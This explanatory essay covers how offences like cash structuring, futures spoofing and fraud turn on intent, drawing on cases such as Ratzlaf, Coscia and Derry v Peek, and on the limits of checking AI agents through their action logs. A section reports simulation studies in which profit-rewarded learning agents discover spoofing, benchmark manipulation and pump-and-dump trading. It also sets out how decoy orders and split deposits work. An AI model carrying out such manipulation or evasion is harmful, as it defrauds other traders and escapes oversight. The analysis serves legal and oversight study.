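# Offences that depend on intent and context, and how prohibitions on AI agents can deal with them

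## How can two identical acts differ in law?

A lawful act and an unlawful one can look the same from outside and differ only in purpose, knowledge or circumstances. For some offences, such as running a red light, a video of the event would nearly settle whether an offence took place. For many others, it would leave much more open. A trader who cancels an order may have changed her mind, or she may have been spoofing, which means trying to mislead other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. False statements, matching prices, repeated messages and logins to someone else's computer raise the same difficulty.

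Courts have long had to judge people whose acts look identical but differ in law. The same difficulty now arises for AI agents, software systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal with little human direction. An obvious way to prevent an agent from committing offences is to list forbidden actions and check its observable record, meaning its orders, messages or commands, against the list. The check cannot find the difference between a lawful and an unlawful act if that difference does not appear in the record. Criminal law has fairly exact terms for where the difference can lie.

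### The parts of an offence

Lawyers divide an offence into elements, and the prosecution has to prove each of them. Conduct is what the person did or, where the law imposes a duty to act, failed to do. A result is something the conduct caused, such as a death or a financial loss, though many offences have no result element. A circumstance is a surrounding fact that the offence requires, such as that the goods belonged to someone else or that the owner had not given permission. The mental element, or *mens rea*, is the state of mind that the offence requires.

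The standard modern account of the mental element comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a draft criminal code published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters wanted legislatures to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms. New Hampshire's Criminal Code uses the same four terms in its *General Requirements of Culpability*. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states whose provisions show the Code's influence.

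The four terms are purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Suppose a man cuts down a tree in his garden and it crushes his neighbour's shed.

- He damages the shed **purposely** if crushing it is his conscious object. He chose the angle of the cut for that reason.
- He damages it **knowingly** if he only wants more light, but is aware that the tree is practically certain to hit the shed.
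- He damages it **recklessly** if he sees a substantial risk that the tree will fall that way, has no justification for running it, and cuts anyway.
- He damages it **negligently** if the risk never occurs to him and should have. He has not even looked which way the trunk leans.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, recklessness and negligence also require a gross lapse, well below what a law-abiding person (for recklessness) or a reasonable person (for negligence) would have done in the man's place. A simple way to tell purpose from knowledge is to imagine that the tree misses the shed. The man who wanted the shed crushed has then failed, but the man who wanted light still gets it, without the damage he expected. The act and the damage to the shed are the same in all four versions.

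The Code attaches these states of mind to individual elements, not to the offence as a whole, which matters a good deal for circumstance elements. Suppose a woman takes the wrong umbrella from a stand, believing it is hers. Her conduct is purposeful, because she means to take that umbrella. But if the offence requires her to know that it belongs to someone else, she is not guilty, because she lacked that knowledge. If negligence were enough, her mistake would help her only if it was not grossly careless.

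If a statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it does not exist. This makes it harder to escape liability by deliberately not asking. Some minor offences, and some offences in other statutes, require no mental element. A person can normally be guilty without knowing that his conduct is a crime.

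The Code defines "conduct" as the act together with the accompanying state of mind. The narrower everyday sense, in which conduct is the outward behaviour and the mental element is separate, is more useful for considering what an outsider can see.

### Two shopkeepers at the bank

A grocer and a furniture dealer use the same branch of an American bank. Each deposits $9,500 in cash every day from Monday to Wednesday. The grocer is depositing each day's takings. The dealer has sold a lorry for $28,500 in cash, and he splits the money into three deposits because he has heard that banks report large cash deposits to the government and does not want his reported.

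A bank must file a Currency Transaction Report for a cash transaction of more than $10,000. Cash transactions on the same day count together towards this limit, as El Cronista's *Banks automatically report banking transactions that exceed this amount in cash* explains. If the dealer had made all three visits on Monday, the bank would have had to report them.

The dealer has committed a federal crime, even though he came by his money honestly, and the grocer has not. The offence is structuring, or splitting a transaction that would exceed the threshold into smaller ones. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, covers a person who structures a transaction, or attempts to, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also violating another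 federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

The two cases differ only in the mental element, because only the dealer's purpose is to prevent a report. Both men make three cash deposits of the same size, and the surrounding law is the same for both. The offence requires no result, since an attempt is enough.

The grocer also differs from the other man in that he never had a single large sum to break up, though the deposit slips do not show this. But suppose the grocer leaves his takings in the safe until Sunday, then carries the $28,500 to the bank over three days because his insurer covers no more than $9,500 in transit. Both men have now divided a sum into the same parts on a similar timetable, and they differ only in their purpose.

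The reporting threshold is a policy choice and may change. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, it was still $10,000 in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that his department was working on increases. The *STREAMLINE Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would raise it to $30,000. The dealer could then hand over all his money at once without triggering a report, so he would have no reporting requirement to evade.

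### How much must the depositor know?

Even within this one offence, purpose and knowledge do not always occur together. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how much knowledge the prosecution must prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf had lost $160,000 at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash, and an official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000, but not a payment by cashier's cheque. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to go round the local banks. When he learned that banks also had to report, he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, all from different banks.

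Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' duty and had structured the transactions to avoid it. But the penalty clause in force at the time applied to a person "willfully violating" the law, and he argued that this required him to know that structuring was itself illegal. The Court agreed by five votes to four and overturned his conviction.

Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion rests partly on the text, because the word "willfully" would add nothing if a purpose to evade the report were enough. It also rests on the claim that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". Her main example is a business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. She also mentions people who fear that the bank's reports might attract burglars, or who want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. These people resemble the dealer,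 not the grocer, because they all intend that the bank file no report. Their motives are more sympathetic than a drug trafficker's, but motive (why a person wants what he is aiming at) is different from purpose.

Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, thought it was enough that the defendant knew of the reporting requirement and structured transactions to evade it. Such a defendant already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions, so he can hardly claim to have been trapped. This seems the stronger position on the general principles of criminal law, and it fits the Model Penal Code, under which acting knowingly normally satisfies a requirement of wilfulness. The majority had the stronger argument about this statute's wording, or at least one that Congress could answer only by changing the wording.

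Congress did so within nine months. On 23 September 1994 it gave the structuring section its own penalty clause, which in the U.S. Code applies to "whoever violates this section" and does not mention wilfulness. Ginsburg's business owner therefore commits the offence today even if she has never heard of it. Williams argues in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes* that the *Ratzlaf* reading may well still apply to other financial and regulatory offences whose definitions contain the word "willful".

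A legislature can therefore greatly change what an offence covers without changing anything that a bank clerk could see. Before the amendment, a depositor who meant to avoid the report but did not know that structuring was a crime was not guilty of the criminal offence, but the same deposits would make that depositor guilty afterwards.

Prosecutors can still prove the mental element. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that a jury may infer knowledge from what the defendant did. According to the dissent, Ratzlaf told the casino's staff that he wanted no written report, and at some banks he and his wife tried to buy a cheque each but cancelled when they learned that the two together would trigger a report. Cancelling at that point is strong evidence that he was trying to avoid a report. But this evidence came from conversations and abandoned purchases, so it would not appear in a list of the cheques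 he did buy.

### One movement under several descriptions

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional *under a description*, so the same action can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man sawing a plank may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it belongs to Smith. "Sawing a plank" and "sawing Smith's plank" both describe the same movement of his arm, but he is intentionally doing only the first. Anscombe's test was to ask him why he is doing it. If he can honestly reply "I didn't know I was doing that", the action was not intentional under the description used in the question.

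The test works well for the two deposits. "Making a deposit that leads to no report" truly describes what both the grocer and the dealer do. If they were asked why they were doing that, the dealer would have a reason, even if he didn't share it, while the grocer would be puzzled by the question. An observer could therefore describe both deposits accurately and still not know which man committed the offence.

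Other descriptions depend on the setting. John Searle, an American philosopher, expressed this with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021), in *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, illustrate it with a piece of paper that counts as money in a bank and a position on a chessboard that counts as checkmate. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, gives the example of paper with certain European Union symbols, which counts as money in the context of the Union. The paper's status as money comes from rules that people accept, not from its physical properties.

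In 1862 the United States put a duty of two cents on cheques of twenty dollars or more. A man who had twenty dollars to pay could avoid the duty by writing two cheques for ten. The Supreme Court held in 1873 that he was within his rights, in a passage that the majority in *Ratzlaf* quoted with approval. Like the dealer, he deliberately divided a payment to stay under a threshold and avoid an official requirement, but his act was lawful because no rule made splitting for that purpose an offence.

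Searle's formula leaves open what belongs in the context, C. For checkmate, C need only include the positions of the pieces and the rules of chess. For structuring, C has to include the depositor's purpose as well as the reporting rule. A complete account of the deposit therefore needs both Anscombe's point and Searle's formula, because it has to describe the depositor's aims and the institutions around him.

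### What the observable record may lack

When a lawful act and an unlawful one look the same in the observable record, they may differ in the actor's purpose, the actor's knowledge, or the surrounding circumstances. The distinction matters because an overseer would have to look for each in a different place.

In the case of the dealer and the insured grocer, the record shows the date and amount of every deposit but not its *purpose*, and more records of the same kind would not help. An overseer has to infer the purpose from other behaviour, such as a cancelled purchase or a request for no paperwork, or from what the person said about it.

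*Knowledge* can be missing independently. A third depositor, a widow, might divide a large sum exactly as the dealer does because her brother told her never to take more than $9,500 to the bank at a time, without telling her why. Since she has never heard of the report, she cannot be trying to evade it. The useful evidence in her case is whether anything had informed her of the report, such as a notice on the counter, a leaflet or a remark from the clerk. The U.S. Supreme Court cited an earlier case about carrying cash across the border, in which the government's posted notices of the reporting rule supported an inference that the traveller had broken it wilfully.

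*Surrounding facts* are the easiest of the three to deal with, at least in principle. The dealer's bank does not know that his $28,500 came from one sale, but a bill of sale exists and someone could obtain it. Ratzlaf went to a different bank for each cheque, so an investigator would have to combine the banks' records to see the whole series. Whether someone gave permission or consent is often also a fact that one record lacks and another contains, but it can be hard to recover if the permission was given in a passing conversation.

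An overseer who sees one deposit may lack all three, and they interact, since what a person knows is usually some fact about the surroundings. Even with complete information, people can disagree over whether a general word covers the facts, an uncertainty that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture. The dealer's case raises no such doubt. Once his purpose is known, his deposit is structuring, even though the deposit slips look like the grocer's.

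## When is a cancelled order spoofing?

American law defines spoofing by what the trader intended when she placed the order, although one might expect it to be the easiest offence for an overseer to recognise from outward conduct. Spoofing consists entirely of messages to the exchange, and a futures exchange records far more than a deposit slip does. It stores every order, change and cancellation, with times accurate to a fraction of a second.

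### A small order and three large ones

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of orders that nobody has yet accepted. A trader who posts a limit order commits to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price or better. The order stays in the book until somebody trades against it or the trader cancels it. Buy orders are called bids, and sell orders are called offers. A trader who wants to trade immediately can accept the best price already in the book.

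The book also shows how much people want to buy and sell at each price, though usually not who they are. If offers greatly outweigh bids, the price is more likely to fall, and many trading programs use that balance to predict the next price move. A spoofer takes advantage of those predictions.

Suppose one oil futures contract covers 1,000 barrels, so a one-cent move is worth $10 per contract. The lowest offer is $70.03 and the highest bid is $70.00. A trader wants ten contracts but doesn't want to pay $70.03. She bids $70.01 for ten, and nobody responds. She then posts three offers of 100 contracts each, at $70.04, $70.05 and $70.06.

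| Price | Side | Contracts before the large offers | Contracts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70.06 | Offer | 20 | 120 |
| $70.05 | Offer | 20 | 120 |
| $70.04 | Offer | 20 | 120 |
| $70.03 | Offer | 20 | 20 |
| $70.01 | Bid | 10 (hers) | 10 (hers) |
| $70.00 | Bid | 20 | 20 |
| $69.99 | Bid | 20 | 20 |
| $69.98 | Bid | 20 | 20 |

Before the trader placed her three large offers, the book held offers for 80 contracts and bids for 70. Now it holds offers for 380 while bids stay at 70, which makes heavy selling look likely. A program that trades on this balance sells her ten contracts at $70.01, the highest bid. Within milliseconds, she cancels the three large offers. She has paid two cents less than the lowest offer, which saves her $200.

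She can then do the same in reverse. She offers her ten contracts at $70.02, posts large bids at lower prices, and cancels the bids once someone who expects the price to rise has bought from her. The round trip earns her $100 in perhaps a second, and she can repeat it all day.

Her large offers were real in that anyone could have accepted them while they were open. She relied on nobody doing so, because the offers were open only briefly and a buyer would normally take the 20 contracts at $70.03 first.

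### The same orders from a market maker

A market maker is a firm that posts bids and offers at the same time, hoping to buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. Suppose one such firm owns 300 more contracts than it wants and posts the same three offers to sell the excess. It also bids $70.01 for ten contracts, because it has agreed with the exchange to keep prices on both sides of the book. Somebody sells it the ten. A few milliseconds later, a news service reports a fire at a major export terminal. Oil is now worth more, and faster traders will buy anything offered at $70.04, so the firm cancels all three offers.

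The exchange has now logged the same sequence twice: a bid for ten, three offers of 100, a purchase of ten and three cancellations. The prices and intervals can be identical too.

The market maker and the spoofer differ in whether they wanted to sell. Asking whether each expected to cancel would not help much, because a market maker knows it will cancel most of its orders when the price next changes. If a buyer had taken all 300 contracts before the news broke, the market maker would have got what it wanted, but the spoofer would have been unpleasantly surprised, because she never wanted to sell them and would have had to buy them back. The same test separated the man who wanted his neighbour's shed crushed from the man who only wanted more light.

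An overseer with a time-stamped news feed could clear the market maker in this instance. A long series of trades would help more, because news like a fire at an export terminal would not repeatedly break just after the same trader's small order had traded. But even a regular pattern can be innocent. Some market-making programs cancel all their orders after every trade and post new ones a cent or two away, because each trade gives them information about the price. For these programs, the overseer would learn more from the orders they post next.

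### What the statute forbids

Congress banned spoofing on futures markets in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The ban, in section 6c(a)(5)(C) of title 7 of the U.S. Code, defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the "intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

The trader must already intend to cancel the order when she places it. If she posts an offer in good faith and changes her mind a millisecond later, she has not spoofed. The definition does cover her if she posts the offer meaning to cancel it, even if somebody accepts it before she can withdraw it. A cancellation is therefore only evidence of what she intended when she placed the order. It is not enough to establish the offence and, under the definition's wording, is not necessary either.

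The same subsection contains two other bans. One covers intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading during the closing period of the day. The other forbids trading that "violates bids or offers", which means passing over the best available price, for example by paying $70.05 when somebody is offering at $70.03. Kluchenek (2013) observed in *Deterring Disruption* that this second ban mentions no state of mind and so appears to create strict liability, which requires no mental element, and the regulator read it the same way. An exchange could check for violated bids and offers with a short program that compares each trade with the order book at that moment. No equally short program could detect spoofing, because the order book does not record the trader's intent.

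In May 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, published its interpretation of all three bans, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). Under this interpretation, spoofing requires some degree of intent beyond recklessness. A trader who posts more offers than she can afford to honour, knowing she may have to withdraw some, may be reckless, but that alone does not make her a spoofer. A trader who cancels the rest of a partly filled order in good faith is not spoofing either.

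The guidance also gives examples of spoofing, which include posting or cancelling orders to overload an exchange's quotation system, to delay other people's trades, to give a false impression of how much people want to trade, or to push the price artificially up or down. The oil trader fits the last two. To tell spoofing from legitimate trading, the CFTC considers the market context, the person's pattern of trading, how often her orders are filled and any other relevant facts. But it does not require a pattern, and a single order can be a violation.

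Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dodd Frank Disruptive Trading Provisions* (2013), a law firm's summary of the guidance, noted that the CFTC refused to read a requirement of manipulative intent into the bans, which it treats as separate from the rules against manipulation. The definition of spoofing can therefore cover someone who has no wish to deceive anybody. Suppose an engineer sends a live order to test a new connection, planning to withdraw it two seconds later. She meets the definition because she intends to cancel before execution. A prosecutor would probably not pursue her, but she has to rely on the prosecutor's judgment because the definition doesn't exempt her.

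"Pinging" is a less artificial case. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, describe it as placing an order between the best bid and the best offer, without intending it to execute, and cancelling it almost at once. High-frequency traders, whose programs send and cancel orders within milliseconds, do this to find large orders that the book does not display. The three researchers treat spoofing as illegal and pinging as merely controversial. On their own description, however, pinging seems to satisfy the American definition just as well as a decoy does. A firm accused of it would probably reply that it was quite willing to trade, since one way to find a hidden order is to trade against it. That is again a claim about intent. (European Union law also looks at the misleading signals that an order gives, whatever its purpose.)

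### How much does a cancellation prove?

An overseer learns almost nothing about whether an order was a decoy from seeing it cancelled if honest traders also cancel nearly all of their orders. The defendant in the leading American case told the court that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. If honest traders cancel at that rate and spoofers cancel every decoy, a decoy is only about 1.02 times as likely to be cancelled as an honest order (100 divided by 98). If one order in 1,000 on an exchange is a decoy, then about 1.02 in 1,000 cancelled orders are decoys.

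The size of an order and the speed of its cancellation are also weak evidence of spoofing on their own. Pension funds post large orders, and all high-frequency traders cancel fast. Comparing one trader's orders with each other is more informative. If her small orders trade regularly and her large ones on the opposite side almost never do, the difference is probably deliberate rather than chance.

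### The trader who asked for a decoy

Michael Coscia ran a firm called Panther Energy Trading. For about ten weeks from August 2011, soon after the ban took effect, he used two programs to trade much as the oil trader did, posting a small order on one side of the book and large ones on the other. The CFTC first dealt with him through a settlement in July 2013, ordering Coscia and his firm to pay $1.4 million in penalties and give up another $1.4 million in profits, and banning him from trading for a year (Perlman, 2013).

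Criminal charges followed in 2014, and a Chicago jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud. He was sentenced to 36 months in prison. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017) noted that he was the first trader convicted under the spoofing provision, and that his appeal gave a federal appeals court its first chance to interpret it. The Seventh Circuit unanimously upheld the conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

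According to the opinion, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones, so a small order was about 445 times as likely to trade. On the Intercontinental Exchange, 0.5% of his large orders traded.

These figures leave some doubt, since a large order may trade less often simply because it is further from the best price or because fewer people want that much. A prosecution expert therefore compared Coscia with other traders in the same markets. Coscia's average order was about sixteen times the size of his average trade (a ratio of 1,592%). The other traders' ratios ran from 91% to 264%, so they mostly traded in roughly the sizes they displayed.

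Even so, the comparison shows only that his large orders were unusual. The reason for them emerged from the testimony of Jeremiah Park, the programmer who built the software. Coscia had asked him for something that would act "like a decoy" and would help to "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that the large orders should provoke a reaction from other traders' algorithms. He also told the jury when the program cancelled a large order:

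- when a set time had passed, usually a matter of milliseconds;
- when somebody had traded against part of the large order;
- when the small order on the other side had traded completely.

Many legitimate trading programs have a time limit, but the rule about partial trades is much harder to explain innocently. A person who wants to sell 100 contracts is normally pleased to have sold the first ten. She might stop there if the buyer seemed to know something she didn't, but Coscia's program withdrew every time, whoever the buyer was. The last rule cancelled the large order once the small one traded, which makes sense if the large order was meant to help the small one trade.

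An exchange could have calculated the fill rates from Coscia's own orders, and could have made the expert's comparison by adding other traders' orders. But no amount of order data could have shown what Coscia asked for or what Park understood him to want. An analyst with enough orders might have inferred the cancellation rules from the pattern, though with less certainty than Park, who wrote them.

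### Was the definition too vague?

Coscia's main constitutional argument was that the ban was too vague to enforce. Under American law, a criminal statute must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and must not let police and prosecutors choose their targets arbitrarily. Coscia argued that "spoofing" had no settled meaning among traders, and he had stopped using his programs well before the CFTC issued its final guidance. He also argued that the definition could catch ordinary practices, such as fill-or-kill orders, which must be filled completely and immediately or cancelled. And if high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, he argued, nothing tangible distinguished his intent from theirs.

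The Seventh Circuit replied that the statute defines "spoofing", so traders' understanding of the word did not matter. Someone who places a fill-or-kill order wants it to trade and cancels only if a later condition makes that necessary, whereas a spoofer never wants the order to trade. The court also said that the intent requirement limits arbitrary enforcement, because prosecutors can charge only people who they believe a jury will find intended to cancel when they placed the order. Coscia's own conduct clearly fell within the ban, so he could not rely on what might happen to a hypothetical honest trader.

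The court seems right about fair notice. A trader knows whether she hopes that her order will trade, so the definition tells her fairly clearly what to avoid. The contrast with fill-or-kill orders is less sharp than the court suggested, because Coscia's program also cancelled orders when certain conditions were met. It would have been more exact to compare the conditions, since a fill-or-kill order is cancelled because nobody has filled it, whereas Coscia's large orders were cancelled as soon as somebody began to fill them.

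The intent requirement also protects less against arbitrary enforcement than the court suggested. It limits whom a jury may convict, but exchanges and prosecutors decide whom to investigate before hearing from the programmer, when they have mostly order data. Some honest traders will look suspicious in that data.

The court refused to rehear the case in September 2017, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to take it up the following year. Coscia then asked for a new trial. He argued that further trading data and later indictments of other traders for similar conduct showed he had not been the outlier the prosecution described. The Seventh Circuit ruled against him in 2021. His argument had some force against the expert's comparison, because other spoofers among the comparison traders would make his ratios less unusual. It could do little against Park's testimony about decoys, because other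 traders' use of decoys would not change the purpose of Coscia's orders.

In *United States v. Pacilio* (2023), the same court upheld the convictions of two former precious-metals traders and again found that the defendants had fair notice that their scheme was illegal.

In an earlier case, tried in 2019, prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar with conspiracy and with helping Navinder Sarao to spoof. Thakkar had written software for Sarao, a British trader who had pleaded guilty to spoofing. One of its functions kept an order at the back of the queue at its price, where it was least likely to trade. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and the prosecutors dropped them. The function is fairly strong evidence of the user's purpose, but much weaker evidence that the programmer shared that purpose or even knew of it.

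### What do trading agents learn when the reward is profit?

Coscia had to tell Park what he wanted, but a firm that trains an AI agent by reinforcement learning may not have to tell anyone. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. The firm might define the reward as trading profit alone. Several groups have used simulated markets to test whether such training leads to manipulation.

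Spoofing can work only if other traders react to the misleading orders. Wang and Wellman's *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* simulated a market in which some ordinary traders ignored the order book and others used it to predict prices. Misleading orders could shift prices when traders who used the book were present. When the ordinary traders could adapt to the spoofing, fewer of them relied on the book, but in most settings enough still did for spoofing to keep working. Wang and Wellman wrote the spoofer's strategy themselves rather than having the spoofer learn it.

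In an early study by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, a learning agent manages a portfolio of two futures contracts in a rising market. The portfolio's possible levels of growth are cells in a small grid, and the agent moves between them by buying or selling. An obstacle blocks one cell, representing a contract that nobody wants to trade at the agent's price. The agent has four honest actions (buying or selling either contract), a manipulative version of each, and the option of doing nothing. To buy manipulatively, it posts a large sell order, cancels it and then buys at a better price. In the grid, this moves the obstacle out of the way and can bring the agent closer to its target.

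The researchers had included spoofing, along with its benefits, among the agent's available moves, so the agent only had to learn when manipulation is profitable. That result is useful to a regulator because it may suggest which fines or trading costs would make honest trading the better choice. But it is little evidence of whether an agent given only ordinary orders and cancellations would learn to spoof.

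In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) studied manipulation that needs no decoys. A financial benchmark is a published figure used in other contracts to calculate what one party owes the other. In their simulated market, one trader manipulates such a benchmark and profits from the change. The trader used either simple hand-written strategies or strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning, which stores what the agent has learned in a neural network. Manipulation reduced the trader's gains in the market itself but significantly increased its gains from the benchmark.

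Suppose an agent holds contracts elsewhere that gain $5,000 for every cent the benchmark rises, and it can push the benchmark up by a cent by overpaying for oil by $2,000 in total. It makes a net profit of $3,000. Someone who could see only its trades in the oil market would see a clumsy buyer who keeps losing money. The agent need not cancel any orders. The observer is missing a fact about the surrounding circumstances, the agent's position elsewhere, which another firm's records might contain.

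Shearer and Rauterberg also found that with manipulation, the traders as a group, including the manipulator, gained less from trading in the market itself. Their total gains still rose once the manipulator's profit on the benchmark was added. Under natural assumptions, that profit came from outsiders who held the opposite side of the benchmark contracts and might never have traded in this market.

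In 2022, David Byrd published the most direct result on spoofing. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) summarises it as showing that a sufficiently capable learning agent can inadvertently arrive at spoofing as its most profitable policy if other traders in the simulation pay attention to the order book.

These studies showed that manipulation can be the most profitable strategy for an agent to learn. They did not settle how easily an agent would learn it from limited, noisy data, which is all a real trading firm has. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, July 2026) took up that question.

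Their agent trades one asset over 21 steps and must end with none of it, so it can't profit merely by holding an asset that happens to rise. Buying a quantity $v$ in one step permanently raises the market price by $\theta v^{\delta}$, and selling $v$ lowers it by the same amount. The price also moves randomly. The agent pays a surcharge of $\kappa v$ per unit, which affects only that trade. The researchers set $\theta = 0.0001$, $\kappa = 0.0003$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

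The small exponent is what makes manipulation possible. Suppose that the agent buys a quantity $a$ in each of the first 20 steps and sells all $20a$ in the last. Each purchase raises the price by $\theta a^{0.1}$. On average it has bought at 9.5 of these rises above the starting price, and it sells at 20 of them above. That is a gain of 10.5 rises on each of the $20a$ units, before the surcharges on the 20 purchases and the one big sale. The expected profit is therefore

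$$210\,\theta\,a^{1.1} - 420\,\kappa\,a^{2}.$$

The agent loses about 0.105 with $a = 1$ and makes about 0.0005 with $a = 0.07$. Buying 0.07 units still moves the price 77% as far as buying a whole unit, but the surcharge is only about half a per cent as large. The agent can therefore drive up the price cheaply with many tiny purchases before a single sale. The researchers call strategies of this kind pump-and-dump.

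The agent's only inputs were the time, its holdings and the current price, so it had none of these formulas. Early in training it bought and sold more or less at random, but within 500 practice rounds it had settled on buying for 20 steps and selling in the last. The researchers compared it with a conventional method that is given the correct form of the price equations and estimates the three constants from data.

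The agent's profit depended on how volatile the price was. At medium volatility, the agent made a small but statistically significant average profit of 0.0005. The conventional method averaged only 0.0001, although it had ten times as much data. In the calmest market, the conventional method with the larger sample averaged 0.0013, against the agent's 0.0005. At the highest volatility, which the researchers derived from the actual volatility of Microsoft's shares, neither the agent nor a strategy calculated with full knowledge of the equations and constants made a significant profit.

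The answer to the question in the paper's title is therefore a qualified yes, and a few features of the design weaken it further. The researchers show that the reward formula favours buying at every step, and when they reversed the sign of one term, the agent sold first. The rules also forced the agent to close its position at the end. Much of the pump-and-dump pattern therefore came from the reward and the rules, although the agent still had to find quantities small enough to be profitable. The market also has no order book and no other traders, only an equation that responds to each trade, so the agent had no orders to cancel and could not have spoofed.

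Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that an agent can find opportunities for manipulation if the market contains them, since it is rewarded for profit whether or not the profit is honest. They do not claim that learning creates these opportunities. Their conclusion seems a fair reading of the older experiments too. All of them are simulations, and none shows how often a trading agent on a real exchange would learn to spoof.

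Suppose, however, that one did, and that its fill rates matched Coscia's exactly. The exchange's data would look the same as in his case. But there would be no programmer to testify that his client had asked for a decoy, and perhaps no line of code that cancels a large order when somebody begins to fill it. The behaviour would be spread across the weights of a neural network, and the only written instruction might be a formula for profit.

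## When is a false statement fraud?

Fraud usually leaves a record of what somebody said, which an overseer can compare with what turned out to be true. The comparison would reveal false statements, but neither English nor American law treats an honest mistake as fraud.

In English law, the victim of a fraud can sue for deceit. She has to prove five things:

- The defendant made a false representation, by words or conduct.
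- He knew that it was false, or did not care whether it was true.
- He intended her to rely on it.
- She did rely on it.
- She suffered a loss as a result.

Checking the defendant's messages against the facts would establish only that a representation was false. It would not establish what he knew or intended, which are matters of his state of mind, or whether the recipient relied on the representation, which depends partly on what she was thinking.

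### Did the tramway directors lie?

The leading case on the speaker's state of mind is *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company issued a prospectus, a document inviting people to buy shares, which stated that the company had the right to run its trams by steam instead of horses. But the company needed approval from the Board of Trade, a government department, which later refused it. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares in reliance on the prospectus, sued the directors for deceit. He lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, because the directors had honestly believed that approval would come.

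Lord Herschell said in *Derry v Peek* that a claimant can prove fraud by showing that the speaker knew the statement was false, did not believe it, or was reckless, "careless whether it be true or false". He regarded this recklessness as a form of not believing the statement, since a person who doesn't care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it. The Model Penal Code defines recklessness more broadly, so a director who thought approval likely but knew it might not come could be reckless under the Code and still believe what he wrote.

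The grounds for a belief still matter as evidence. Alexi's *The evidence of fraud a defamation of the law* quotes Herschell's complaint that an earlier judge had confused evidence of fraud with fraud itself. A belief can be so unreasonable that a court will not accept that the defendant held it. But if the court accepts that he did, he has not committed fraud, however unreasonable it was. In 1890, Parliament made directors liable for untrue statements in prospectuses unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them. The 1889 test still applies to deceit, according to LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek*, updated in March 2026.

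### Four suppliers and one sentence

Suppose that on Monday four suppliers each write to a customer, "The goods will ship on Friday." Each customer relies on the statement and pays a $5,000 deposit.

Ruth has packed the goods and booked a lorry, and they leave on Friday. Martin is just as confident because his system shows the goods in stock, but a clerk entered the wrong item and he has nothing to send. Ingrid has nothing to send either, but she hasn't checked. She gives every customer the same date because customers who hear a date pay sooner. Neil has the goods but has already sold them to someone else. He never meant to ship them to this customer and wants the deposit to pay his rent.

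The four messages are identical, and delivery records would distinguish only Ruth from the others. Martin may owe his customer compensation for breaking the contract, but he has not committed deceit, because he believed what he wrote. Ingrid has committed deceit under Lord Herschell's test, even though she did not know that her shelf was empty. The evidence against her might be that she had sent the same sentence to forty customers without once opening the stock system. If an AI agent had written her message, its log could show whether it had queried the stock database before it named a date.

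If a returned order happens to restock Ingrid's shelf on Thursday and the goods ship on Friday, her customer has lost nothing and has no claim, even though Ingrid cared no more about the truth in this case.

The false part of Neil's sentence is harder to identify. When he spoke on Monday, Friday's delivery had been neither made nor missed, so he could not lie about it. Courts deal with this by treating anyone who makes a promise as also stating that they intend to keep it. Lord Justice Bowen explained in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885) that the state of a man's mind is a fact just as the state of his digestion is, so he can misrepresent it. Lawyers call a promise made with no intention of keeping it promissory fraud. Neil's implied statement was false on Monday, and would have been even if he had changed his mind on Thursday and shipped after all. Ruth's was true, and a strike that kept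 her lorry in the yard would not change that.

A missed delivery is therefore weak evidence of promissory fraud, much as a cancelled order is weak evidence of spoofing. Courts generally refuse to infer fraud from a broken promise alone, because otherwise any broken contract could become a fraud case. Neil's customer would need further evidence, such as the earlier sale of the same goods.

### Half-truths and silence

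The prospectus in *Derry v Peek* was close to the truth. The directors stated that the company could use steam, but left out the one condition on its doing so. An omission like this can make even a literally true sentence misleading, depending on what the reader already knows.

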